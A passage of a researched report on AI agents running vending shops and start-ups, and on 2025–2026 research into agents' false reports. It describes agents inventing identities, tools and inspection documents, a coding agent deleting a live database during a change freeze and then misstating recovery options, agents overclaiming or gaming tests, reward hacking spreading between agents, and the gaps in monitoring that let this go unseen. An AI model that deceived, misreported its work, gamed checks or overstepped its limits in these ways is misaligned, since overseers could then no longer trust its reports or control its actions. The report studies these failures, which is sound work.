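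The episode may not have been isolated, however. Backlund described another occasion when the agent mentioned a friend it had met about a year earlier at a conference on international snacks. When employees asked it to invite this friend to speak at the office, the agent replied that they had only chatted briefly and that it would not feel comfortable asking. As before, it claimed to have been somewhere in person and then made up a story to rationalise its invented identity. April Fool's Day alone is therefore a less likely explanation, since the agent invented a past on more than one date.

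The customers were also unusual. Willison immediately wondered whether Anthropic's staff would try to trick the machine, and they did. Petersson thought an AI company's office was probably less realistic than the simulation, because researchers treated the agent as a mascot to play with. Backlund disagreed, and expected people to try to fool any agent they could chat with.

This objection is stronger against the shop's financial results than against the identity episode. Customers tricked the agent into many of the discounts. But in every published account, the claim to be human arose from a dispute with Andon Labs over restocking, and customers mainly told the agent that it was wrong.

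A more serious problem is that outsiders have only excerpts of the log, because neither Anthropic, which made the model, nor Andon Labs, which ran the shop, has published it in full. Their accounts also differ. Anthropic wrote that Claudius realised it was April Fool's Day, while Petersson said that a person first asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. If Petersson is right, the agent recovered with help from a human, who suggested the excuse it used.

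Accounts of the episode differ. The Fresh Air interview places the threat to change suppliers before the invented employee, while Anthropic places it after. Petersson said the episode lasted more than about 36 hours. Counted from the afternoon of 31 March, that would run into 2 April, slightly past Anthropic's dates. Lewis-Kraus wrote that Claudius made payments to the invented Venmo account, not that customers did.

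Retellings also change the details. Futurism wrote that Claudius tried to back out by saying it was all a joke, which sounds like a deliberate excuse. In Anthropic's account, Claudius said that somebody else had played the joke on it. The main events appear in several accounts and are fairly well established, but the accounts disagree about their order, which matters to anyone looking for the cause.

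Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People*, a response to the New Yorker article, also objected that words such as "dumbfounded" confuse software with a person. Lewis-Kraus had used that word for Claudius's reaction when Backlund questioned its phone call. Anthropic's own account has the same weakness, since it describes the agent as "irked" and "alarmed". These words suggest causes that nobody has established. Someone who reads that Claudius was angry may feel that the threat to Andon Labs needs no further explanation.

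*A.I. Isn't People* goes further and argues that how language models work is no mystery, since a programmer has written a complete one in 200 lines of code. But knowing the general procedure does not explain why this model produced these sentences on 31 March. Anthropic could not explain it even with both the code and the model.

The messages can be described without emotional words. Although its written instructions described it as a digital agent, the model told several people that it had a body. It kept doing so when they corrected it, and stopped only after recording a meeting that had not happened. A restocking company that lost its contract because of Sarah would lose the same amount whether or not the agent felt anything.

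## 2025: agents that reported work they had not done

After the office shop, Andon Labs installed more vending machines, and by August 2025 it had seven, all at AI companies or firms close to the industry. According to its safety report that month, more than 500 people had used the machines and spent over $14,000. Six different language models had run them, and none had made a meaningful profit, though staff regularly stepped in to help.

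The report contains better evidence about agents falsely reporting their actions than the published excerpts about Claudius do, because in two cases Andon Labs printed the reasoning trace that the agent wrote just before making a false statement.

### A shopping-cart tool with its own documentation

An Andon Labs employee asked the shop agent how it was using Amazon without a visible browser window. The agent, which ran on the GPT-5 model OpenAI had released that month, replied by describing a script for filling Amazon carts that did not exist.

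When the employee doubted this, the agent described the script in detail, including its default settings, the data it returned and a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes. The employee warned that Andon Labs might replace the agent's model or shut the system down, and asked if it was completely sure it had the tool. The agent did not answer yes or no. It promised to stop preparing carts unless someone re-enabled the procedure, which still implied that it had been preparing them until then. It also asked a card holder to buy a $299 Apple Watch.

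The first answer may have been confabulation, since the employee's question assumed that the agent could operate Amazon, and scripts like this are common. The later answers look more like deception. A model normally receives a list of its tools along with its instructions, so the agent could have checked that list each time the employee asked. But Andon Labs published no reasoning from GPT-5 in this exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether the model internally represented the script as fictional. A simple test would have been to ask the same model, in a new conversation with the same tools, what it could do on Amazon.

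### Invented colleagues and an invented inspection

The other two cases involve gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. In the first, the agent invented its four-member pricing team after an Andon Labs employee worried that prices favoured the host company's staff. The team had a pricing lead, a procurement specialist, a compliance officer and a business analyst. The agent said at least two of them had a say in every price change and that the process was regularly audited.

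The employee asked for the names of the people on the team. In its trace, the model noted that it had no names to give and could refer to roles instead. It also wrote that it should not "fabricate real names", and settled on "generic" ones. It then presented four full names as those of the team members.

The names were a deception, since the trace shows that the model had none. The team itself is more safely described as a confabulation. The model acknowledges in the trace that the team's members had no names, but never that there was no team, and Andon Labs did not publish any reasoning for the first answer. For a customer, the invented review process mattered more than the names, because someone who believes that a compliance officer checks the prices has less reason to check them.

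In the second case, the employee asked a second time for the latest monthly safety inspection document. In its trace, the model noted that it had no such file and no function for fetching one. It considered admitting that it didn't have the document or asking where the file was. Then it decided that it could assume the report existed and that no policy prohibited it from generating data. It wrote that it could not guarantee the link was real, then added, "But it's fine." It concluded that it should comply because the user was persistent.

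In its summary, the agent gave an inspection date of 31 July and reported that the wiring and fire suppression met their specifications and that some worn cabinet hinges had been repaired. It ended by offering the employee "an integrity statement".

This is the clearest deception of the three. Announcing the report, Andon Labs described the model as "caught red-handed lying". The model may have assumed that somebody had inspected the machine, but it had acknowledged that it had no document and could not send email. A building manager who trusted the summary might have put off a fire check until 30 August, the date the agent gave for the next inspection. The delay would have put everyone in the office at risk, which makes this an autonomy externality in the strict sense.

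Andon Labs sees the same pattern in practically all the deception it found, with agents inventing something to please a customer. Models' training to please people may contribute to this. In the inspection trace, the model mentions the user's persistence as a reason to comply, which fits that explanation. The small model's case looks worse than GPT-5's partly because its reasoning is available to read, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model was more deceptive.

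All three questioners worked for Andon Labs and were well placed to know the answers. An ordinary customer would probably have believed the inspection report.

### The same behaviour outside the shops

Four months earlier, the research lab Transluce had found similar claims in ordinary chats with a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model said it had run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one exchange it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

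Transluce suggested a partial explanation. The model reasons privately before it answers, and the system discards this reasoning before the next turn. If a user later asks how the model arrived at a number, the model can no longer see its reasoning and may confabulate an answer, such as that it used a laptop. This doesn't explain why the model claimed to have run code in the first place.

Users argued about whether o3 was lying. It had told one user that it needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. No customer would prefer a longer wait, so it looked more as if the model was playing a human worker than lying to gain something. Others replied that a model might learn to describe imaginary effort if automated graders rewarded such descriptions in training. The transcripts alone can't settle whether o3 was lying.

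In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding company Replit that builds software from requests in plain English. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that the rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway.

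The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion. The data could be restored, but if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the error that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, but also reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said there were backups.

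Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known about the recovery options. Without a log or a trace, there is no way to tell which. SFist (2025) also reported his claim that the agent had invented reports and user data to cover up the incident, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reported 4,000 fictional users.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing, and many reports repeated this as a confession. It is better treated as a possible rationalisation, because a model asked to explain a disaster will usually produce an explanation, and panic is a familiar human one. Masad announced changes that did not depend on the agent's account, including separating test databases from live ones.

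The journalist Evan Ratliff received false reports over a longer period. In June 2025, he began building HurumoAI, a start-up in which all the other co-founders and employees were AI agents. They made an app that watches videos on behalf of people who are procrastinating. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff recalled that agents would phone him without warning to describe work they had never done. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he said one agent told him the company had finished user testing with 200 users when it had done no testing.

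Each agent's memory was a document that recorded everything it did and said. When Ratliff asked the chief executive, Kyle Law, about himself, the agent made up a Stanford education and jobs at two earlier start-ups. The conversation went into the document, which the agent consulted before later conversations, so it repeated the story and recorded it again. The document eventually ran to about 300 pages. The technology chief, Ash, did the same with user testing. In a passage quoted in Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025), Ratliff wrote that Ash would mention user testing, save the idea, and then "believe we had in fact done user testing".

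Outsiders could add false memories too. If someone wrote to Kyle about a trip they had supposedly taken together, the agent would agree, claim to remember where they had eaten, and add the friendship to its memory. Ratliff found this very hard to prevent.

Ratliff calls this confabulation, and the word fits, because by the second or third telling the agent's false statement agreed with its own records. His setup encouraged some of it. He had told the agents to play people at a start-up, and he warns that outsiders can't interpret any such experiment without seeing the full instructions. An agent playing a founder needs a past, so an invented degree isn't surprising. The invented user testing is harder to excuse, because the app was real and Ratliff needed to know whether anyone had tried it.

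Ratliff bore most of the harm, and admits that he yelled at the agents. But Kyle also wrote to investors, and R&D World reports that the agent claimed the company had raised a seven-figure sum. That claim would be an externality in the strict sense if an investor relied on it.

### How people catch false reports

The most direct way to catch these false reports is to compare what the agent said with the log of its tool calls. This check would have exposed the inspection email and the code o3 claimed to have run, because the log would have contained no matching command. It works less well for claims about events outside the system. A log can't show whether a technician inspected the machine last month, or whether a script exists on a server that employees can't see, as the GPT-5 agent claimed.

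The agent must also be unable to write to the log. Anyone who had checked Ash's claim against Ash's memory would have found that the two matched.

Logs soon grow too long for people to read in full. Andon Labs' staff could follow almost every conversation with customers, but not all the reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents. The company therefore runs other language models alongside the shopkeepers to look for obvious misbehaviour and report it immediately. To save money, it gives each monitor only a short stretch of messages. The stretches overlap so that related messages are not split up at a boundary.

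Suppose each stretch has 50 messages and shares ten with the next. Two messages up to ten places apart will appear together in at least one stretch, but two that are 50 or more apart never will. A promise to order something and the first sign that the order doesn't exist can easily be hundreds of messages apart. In a stretch that contains only the promise, it looks like good customer service. Andon Labs acknowledges that its monitors often lack the context to determine whether a statement is true.

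To make up for this, the company periodically exports an agent's whole history and gives it to a reasoning model in the longest chunks that model can take. This review can connect events that are much further apart, but it happens after the customer has received the false statement. The reviewing model also only reads text, so it can't tell an invented link from a real one without someone opening it.

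Andon Labs also uses two methods that rely on what the agent writes about itself. It prompts the agent daily to reflect on its goals and actions. It also lets the agent keep notes, which the agent is told nobody else can see, although staff and monitors read them. The notes might reveal a plan to mislead customers, but an agent that has mistaken a false memory for a fact will repeat it there. Andon Labs has also published that the notes are not private, so future models may learn from their training data that people read such notes.

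The reasoning trace has a similar weakness. Some models' reasoning is hidden and their only visible output is tool calls, so Andon Labs instructs them to summarize their reasoning. Andon Labs expects that a more capable model could leave its real motives out of the summary.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination, the tendency to state made-up facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases, it confessed to hallucinations that had not happened, so about one confession in five was false.

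A shop owner might accept that many false alarms. The bigger problem is that a model won't confess to something it hasn't identified as wrong. The method works better for cases like the inspection report, where the trace contained the truth, than for cases like Ash's user testing.

### Counting false reports in 2026

None of these cases shows how often agents make false action reports. Andon Labs chose its examples because they were interesting. Ratliff told Scientific American that about 10% of what his agents told him was "completely made-up", but this was only his impression. By 2026, researchers were counting false reports systematically, mostly among agents that write software or do research.

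The highest figure comes from research agents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its creators inspected. Invalid results can be honest mistakes, so the figure does not measure fabrication alone. According to *Beyond fabrication*, such evidence comes almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single AI judge, and no known study had compared their verdicts, claim by claim, with the judgements of people who had not seen those verdicts.

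*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found a much lower rate among failures that users had reported. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented its own actions. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. False accounts of an agent's tools or abilities, like GPT-5's shopping script, made up 3.1% of the failures. The 10.3% is similar to Ratliff's estimate, but his is a share of everything the agents told him. The paper's figure is a share of the failures that users noticed and reported, so it leaves out false reports that users still believed.

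A third study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), examined what unfaithful reports contain. It found that 235 claims, or 69.3%, overstated how well the task had succeeded. The largest group, with 110 claims, presented unfinished work as complete. Another 71 wrongly stated that the software would handle a particular situation.

Many of these agents had done real work. One merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the request it was supposed to update used code from a contributor's separate copy, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main project instead. Every step would appear in a log, and a monitor that only checked for an upload would have approved the report. To catch the mistake, someone had to compare the result with the original request. A shop agent would make the same kind of mistake if it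 ordered 40 lunches but had them sent to the wrong building.

The research group Epoch AI found reports that misled without saying anything directly untrue. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better training method. The test compared their results with the gain from a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method, which apparently copied earlier ones, achieved 15% of the human gain after an adjustment for its slower training.

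Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance raise the best score. For example, if a useless method scores 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of two points between runs, the best of five runs will score about 52.3 on average, so the method appears to work. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out.

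Transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The write-ups might not count as deceptive under a strict definition that requires a false statement. They still mislead the reader through what the agent left out, so checking each sentence against the log would not reveal the problem.

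GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably encountered in its training data. Its write-up did not mention the source, although the model had searched for the method by name while working. A handful of write-ups are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that some of the strongest models still had this problem in October 2026.

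Developers now look for this behaviour in their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found when people used GPT-5.6 for coding. The paper also cites an experiment in which Guo and colleagues made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files, and agents hid the obstacle and reported success.

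Anthropic also acknowledges the risk that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its helper agents' claims to users without verifying them. In that case, the agent that tells the user the work is finished has neither done any of the work nor checked the log.

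## Late 2025: adding procedures, managers and more agents

Anthropic had partly blamed the first office shop's losses on missing tools, so during 2025 it rebuilt the business around Claudius. It described the results that December in a report on Project Vend's second phase. Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also got better software, a manager and a colleague, and expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London.

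### What made the shop profitable

Claudius now had a customer database for orders and deliveries, and an inventory system that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. It could compare prices and suppliers in a web browser, set itself reminders, and create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything. It still could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping or add special defences against trickery.

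Anthropic says compulsory procedures were among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before replying, instead of guessing. Prices tended to be higher and waits longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

Anthropic also credits Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's charts show a profit margin above 40% on branded stress balls. The hats lost about 50%, and Anthropic isn't sure why the agent sold them so cheaply.

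The Decoder also reads the charts as showing steady weekly profits from October 2025. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions over the same months and kept no unchanged shop for comparison. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, just before the profits steadied. The customers, Anthropic's own staff, were also getting tired of pressing for discounts. People still stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals.

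### A manager that approved eight requests in nine

The manager agent, Seymour Cash, had the title of chief executive and a tool for setting targets, such as 100 sales in a week. Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel for agents. In one message, Seymour insisted on approving all financial decisions and banned margins below 50%. Seymour also set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and reported $2,649.20 earned and $12,287.25 to go, but the correct remainder was $12,350.80.

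After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

Giving fewer discounts but more refunds could easily cost the shop more than it saved. Suppose the shop buys a shirt for $12 and sells it for $20. A 25% discount still leaves a profit of $3, but a full refund leaves a loss of $12 if the customer keeps the shirt. Anthropic published the relative changes without dollar amounts, so outsiders can't calculate the net effect on profit. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of the manager.

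Anthropic attributes this to Seymour and Claudius running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. A second reviewer helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Suppose a worker and a manager each accept 10% of bad deals. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of bad deals get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% do, the same as with no manager.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a standard formula for two reviewers whose errors are partly correlated. If each reviewer has error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong in *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of cases. With *p* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.36, both are wrong in 4.2% of cases, about four times the 1% rate for independent reviewers.

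The correlation of 0.36 is an average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family, using readings of the models' internal activity as they judged true and false claims. Claudius and Seymour were probably more alike than that. A manager from another developer would not have helped much. Pairs from different families had a lower correlation, 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second way of reading the same models reversed the order. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

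Giving agents separate roles may not lead them to make different choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. Making one agent the chief executive and having it assign work to the others made little difference to how the games turned out.

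The approval figures alone don't prove that Seymour had poor judgement, because many of Claudius's requests may have been reasonable. But Seymour could only give a second opinion from the same model, which may have had the same blind spots. That would explain why the inventory system helped more than the manager. The inventory listed purchase prices, so Claudius could see when it was about to sell something below cost.

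### Overnight messages and a payment crisis

Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour had been chatting all night and had drifted to the subject of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, saying the business had gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" on four continents. Claudius confirmed all of this and mentioned 27 notes documenting the progress. The shops were on two continents at most, so the agents were also endorsing each other's false reports.

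The August 2025 safety report from Andon Labs describes a case in which customers wanted refunds that only the company's staff could issue, and the staff did not respond for some time. A manager agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 could do little except wait or tell the customers about the delay. Instead, it wrote in its reasoning about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and its empire facing annihilation after 30 minutes without an answer. It also created many tasks and notes in the same style, most of them useless.

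Andon Labs found that such language grows over time, as models respond to their own and each other's messages. Messages between agents were consistently wordier and less professional than messages to customers. For example, after a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, a worker agent promised a proposal within two hours and the manager hailed an "empire transformation". In extreme cases, the sense of urgency was so great that agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Andon Labs gives no measurements of this, and the published trace of the payment crisis contains only one agent's reasoning, so it can't show how much the other agents contributed.

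Anthropic had seen a similar pattern before either report. For the Claude 4 system card of May 2025, it connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them almost no instructions. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies typically moved from philosophy to effusive thanks and then to spiritual or poetic messages. The word "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of the transcripts, on average 54 times. Even in tests that gave the model a task or role, about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns. The messages in the payment crisis were about disaster rather than bliss, but in both cases they became steadily more extreme while nobody outside the conversation interrupted.

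A snack shop has little to do at night, which may have contributed to the overnight chats. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how ideas spread from agent to agent and found that idle agents, with no task or identity of their own, were more susceptible.

More forceful instructions eventually stopped most of Seymour's rambling. Letting the agents end their conversations might also have worked, since the copies of Claude Opus 4 did so after about seven turns when they could, usually before the spiritual stage. The topic varies between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of a later version of the test, lists consciousness as the main subject for Sonnet 4, at about 72%, but conversation itself for the newer Haiku 4.5.

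### Credit, onions and a new chief executive

Customers could still talk the agents into terrible deals. At one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" with everything priced at $1, and offered a customer $50 of store credit at that price. Another customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for 1,000 of the $50 credits. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben told it to do the math correctly, and it agreed that he should get $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit, so he ended up with about $49,000 of credit without paying any money.

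The agent had also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone questioned the finances, it sent Andon Labs an urgent alert that goods costing about $493,345 had brought in $40. In the alert, it still called Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection". It eventually cancelled the happy-hour orders.

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could bring it back on track. Employees and well-meaning customers gave those reminders, which was meant to be Seymour's job.

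In Project Vend, Seymour also made mistakes. A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly, and the two sides would settle the difference from the market price. If onions rose to $0.90, the shop would owe $100. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

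Claudius also let an employee change who ran the business. During a vote on a name for the new manager agent, one employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with electing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people running the project had to give the job back to Seymour.

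The shop would have borne most of these losses, but another case had more potential to harm others. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to message the thieves, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It also tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic again suspected that the cause was the models' training to be helpful, and a better model might refuse more of these requests. But to know who holds office in a company or who is entitled to give orders, an agent also needs records it can trust. People once copied an employee's Slack profile and tricked an Andon Labs agent, which saw only the display name, into agreeing to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs lost nothing because a person still had to place the order.

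### The newsroom test

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the experiment to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described what happened in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

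The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and enforced its rules while only a few people were writing to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. The reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Her colleague Rob Barry cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

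Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs far more than the $80 limit, so either a person approved that purchase or the limit wasn't enforced. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though Stern's team later returned the console.

One of Claudius's false claims about its own actions directly affected someone, which makes it an externality in the strict sense, though a tiny one. Claudius told a journalist it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her searching for it.

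After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour. The new version ended the free promotion and at first refused requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring the staff "fun, joy and excitement", along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. In the minutes, the board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, and after the two discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

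Seymour, the manager, ran on the same model as Claudius and also relied on Claudius for its information about the board, after Claudius had already accepted the forgery. A human chief executive would presumably have known whether the company had a board. Anthropic later tested how agents cope with unreliable informants by giving a model reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At the highest rates of lying, the Sonnet models chose the right route only about 62% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so careful comparison could reveal contradictions, but Seymour had only one informant.

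Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have unravelled because its full context window made it easier to lose track of goals and rules. The length of Long's first conversation is consistent with that explanation. Prolonged pressure may also matter because, as *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, each additional turn gives a model another chance to move towards what the user seems to want. Logan Graham of Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions his company sells.

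The journalists already had a week of practice when they tried the second setup, so the test was not a fair comparison of the two. Still, adding a manager and a newer model wasn't enough to stop a determined customer with a forged PDF.

### Can one agent's cheating spread to the others?

By late 2026, companies were running agents in far larger groups, where one agent's misconduct might influence the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, looking at reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly.

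Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent would therefore either fail the test or report it. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file containing their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

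The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

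The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of a teammate's example, because the team instructions also included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. In an experiment that kept the sentence throughout, one accepted cheat still raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Even a rejected solution shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

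Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing carried a label. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

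The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This doesn't mean that one developer has solved the problem. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from teammates' code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. In their tests, a separate reviewing agent reduced the number of cheats that got through but could also reject honest solutions.

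A business could reproduce some of these conditions. Suppose a manager agent requires 100 sales a week and counts whatever its workers enter. One worker gives away 20 drinks and records them as sales, and the system marks the target as met. Workers at other branches who read the record can see how to do the same and may conclude that it is allowed.

But a shopkeeper usually has honest ways to improve sales, whereas Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, and the experimenters planted most of the first cheats. The agents also worked only briefly. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% when the first agents had seen no cheat. A shop agent that relies on notes for months might therefore inherit less bad behaviour than the 94% figure suggests, unless the notes include the cheat itself.

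*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary business. It compares single agents with teams on 12 tasks, ten of which asked for consulting proposals based on cases where US regulators had taken action against companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discrimination. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored higher than the single agents' on business value but lower on ethics. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also judged the teams' work less ethical, giving it 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

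The teams divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. In the software tasks, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking further.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05. In a task that rewarded recommending popular but false news stories, single agents and teams both behaved better, but the gap did not shrink. Shen and colleagues therefore advise companies to test a team of agents as a whole, even when each member has passed its own tests.

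## Research on why long runs go wrong

The people running the shops in 2025 changed so many things at once that no one could tell from the shops why the agents went wrong. Researchers have looked for causes in smaller experiments, where they can edit an agent's history or notes and keep everything else the same. They have proposed four main explanations. An agent's errors may compound because it later reads its own false messages and notes. Its goal or character may drift. Its training may have rewarded it for pleasing people or seeming to succeed. It may also have no access to the real causes of its conduct, and so make up explanations afterwards.

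### One error in a thousand steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 99.9%, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing 2,000 steps without an error is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how long a task a model can finish with probability *s*. If *p* is the reliability per step, the length is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 99.9% reliability, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps. At 99.99%, the length rises to about 6,900 steps, so an improvement that is barely noticeable in a single step lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

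The formula assumes that one error ruins the whole task. A shopkeeper can correct most mistakes, so how long the agent keeps acting on them also matters. In a simple model, the agent's beliefs about the business are either all correct or partly false. At each step, correct beliefs become partly false with probability *a*, and partly false beliefs become correct again with probability *r*. In the long run, the agent's beliefs are partly false for a share *a*/(*a* + *r*) of the time.

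| Chance that a false belief starts | Chance of recovering | Average length of a false belief | Long-run share of time in error | 2,000-step runs without a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 50% | 13.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 2% | 13.5% |
| 0.00002 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 2% | 96% |

The 50% figure applies to a very long run. An agent that starts with correct beliefs would spend about 38% of its first 2,000 steps in error.

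The time in error depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so in principle prevention works as well as recovery. But prevention would require cutting false beliefs from one in 1,000 steps to one in 50,000. Recovery only requires the agent to notice a mistake within about 20 steps, which a regular inventory check might achieve. The Gemini agent that recovered in the first vending simulation took roughly 800 messages to do so. Even quick recovery doesn't prevent all harm, because an agent can send a supplier a false accusation within 20 steps.

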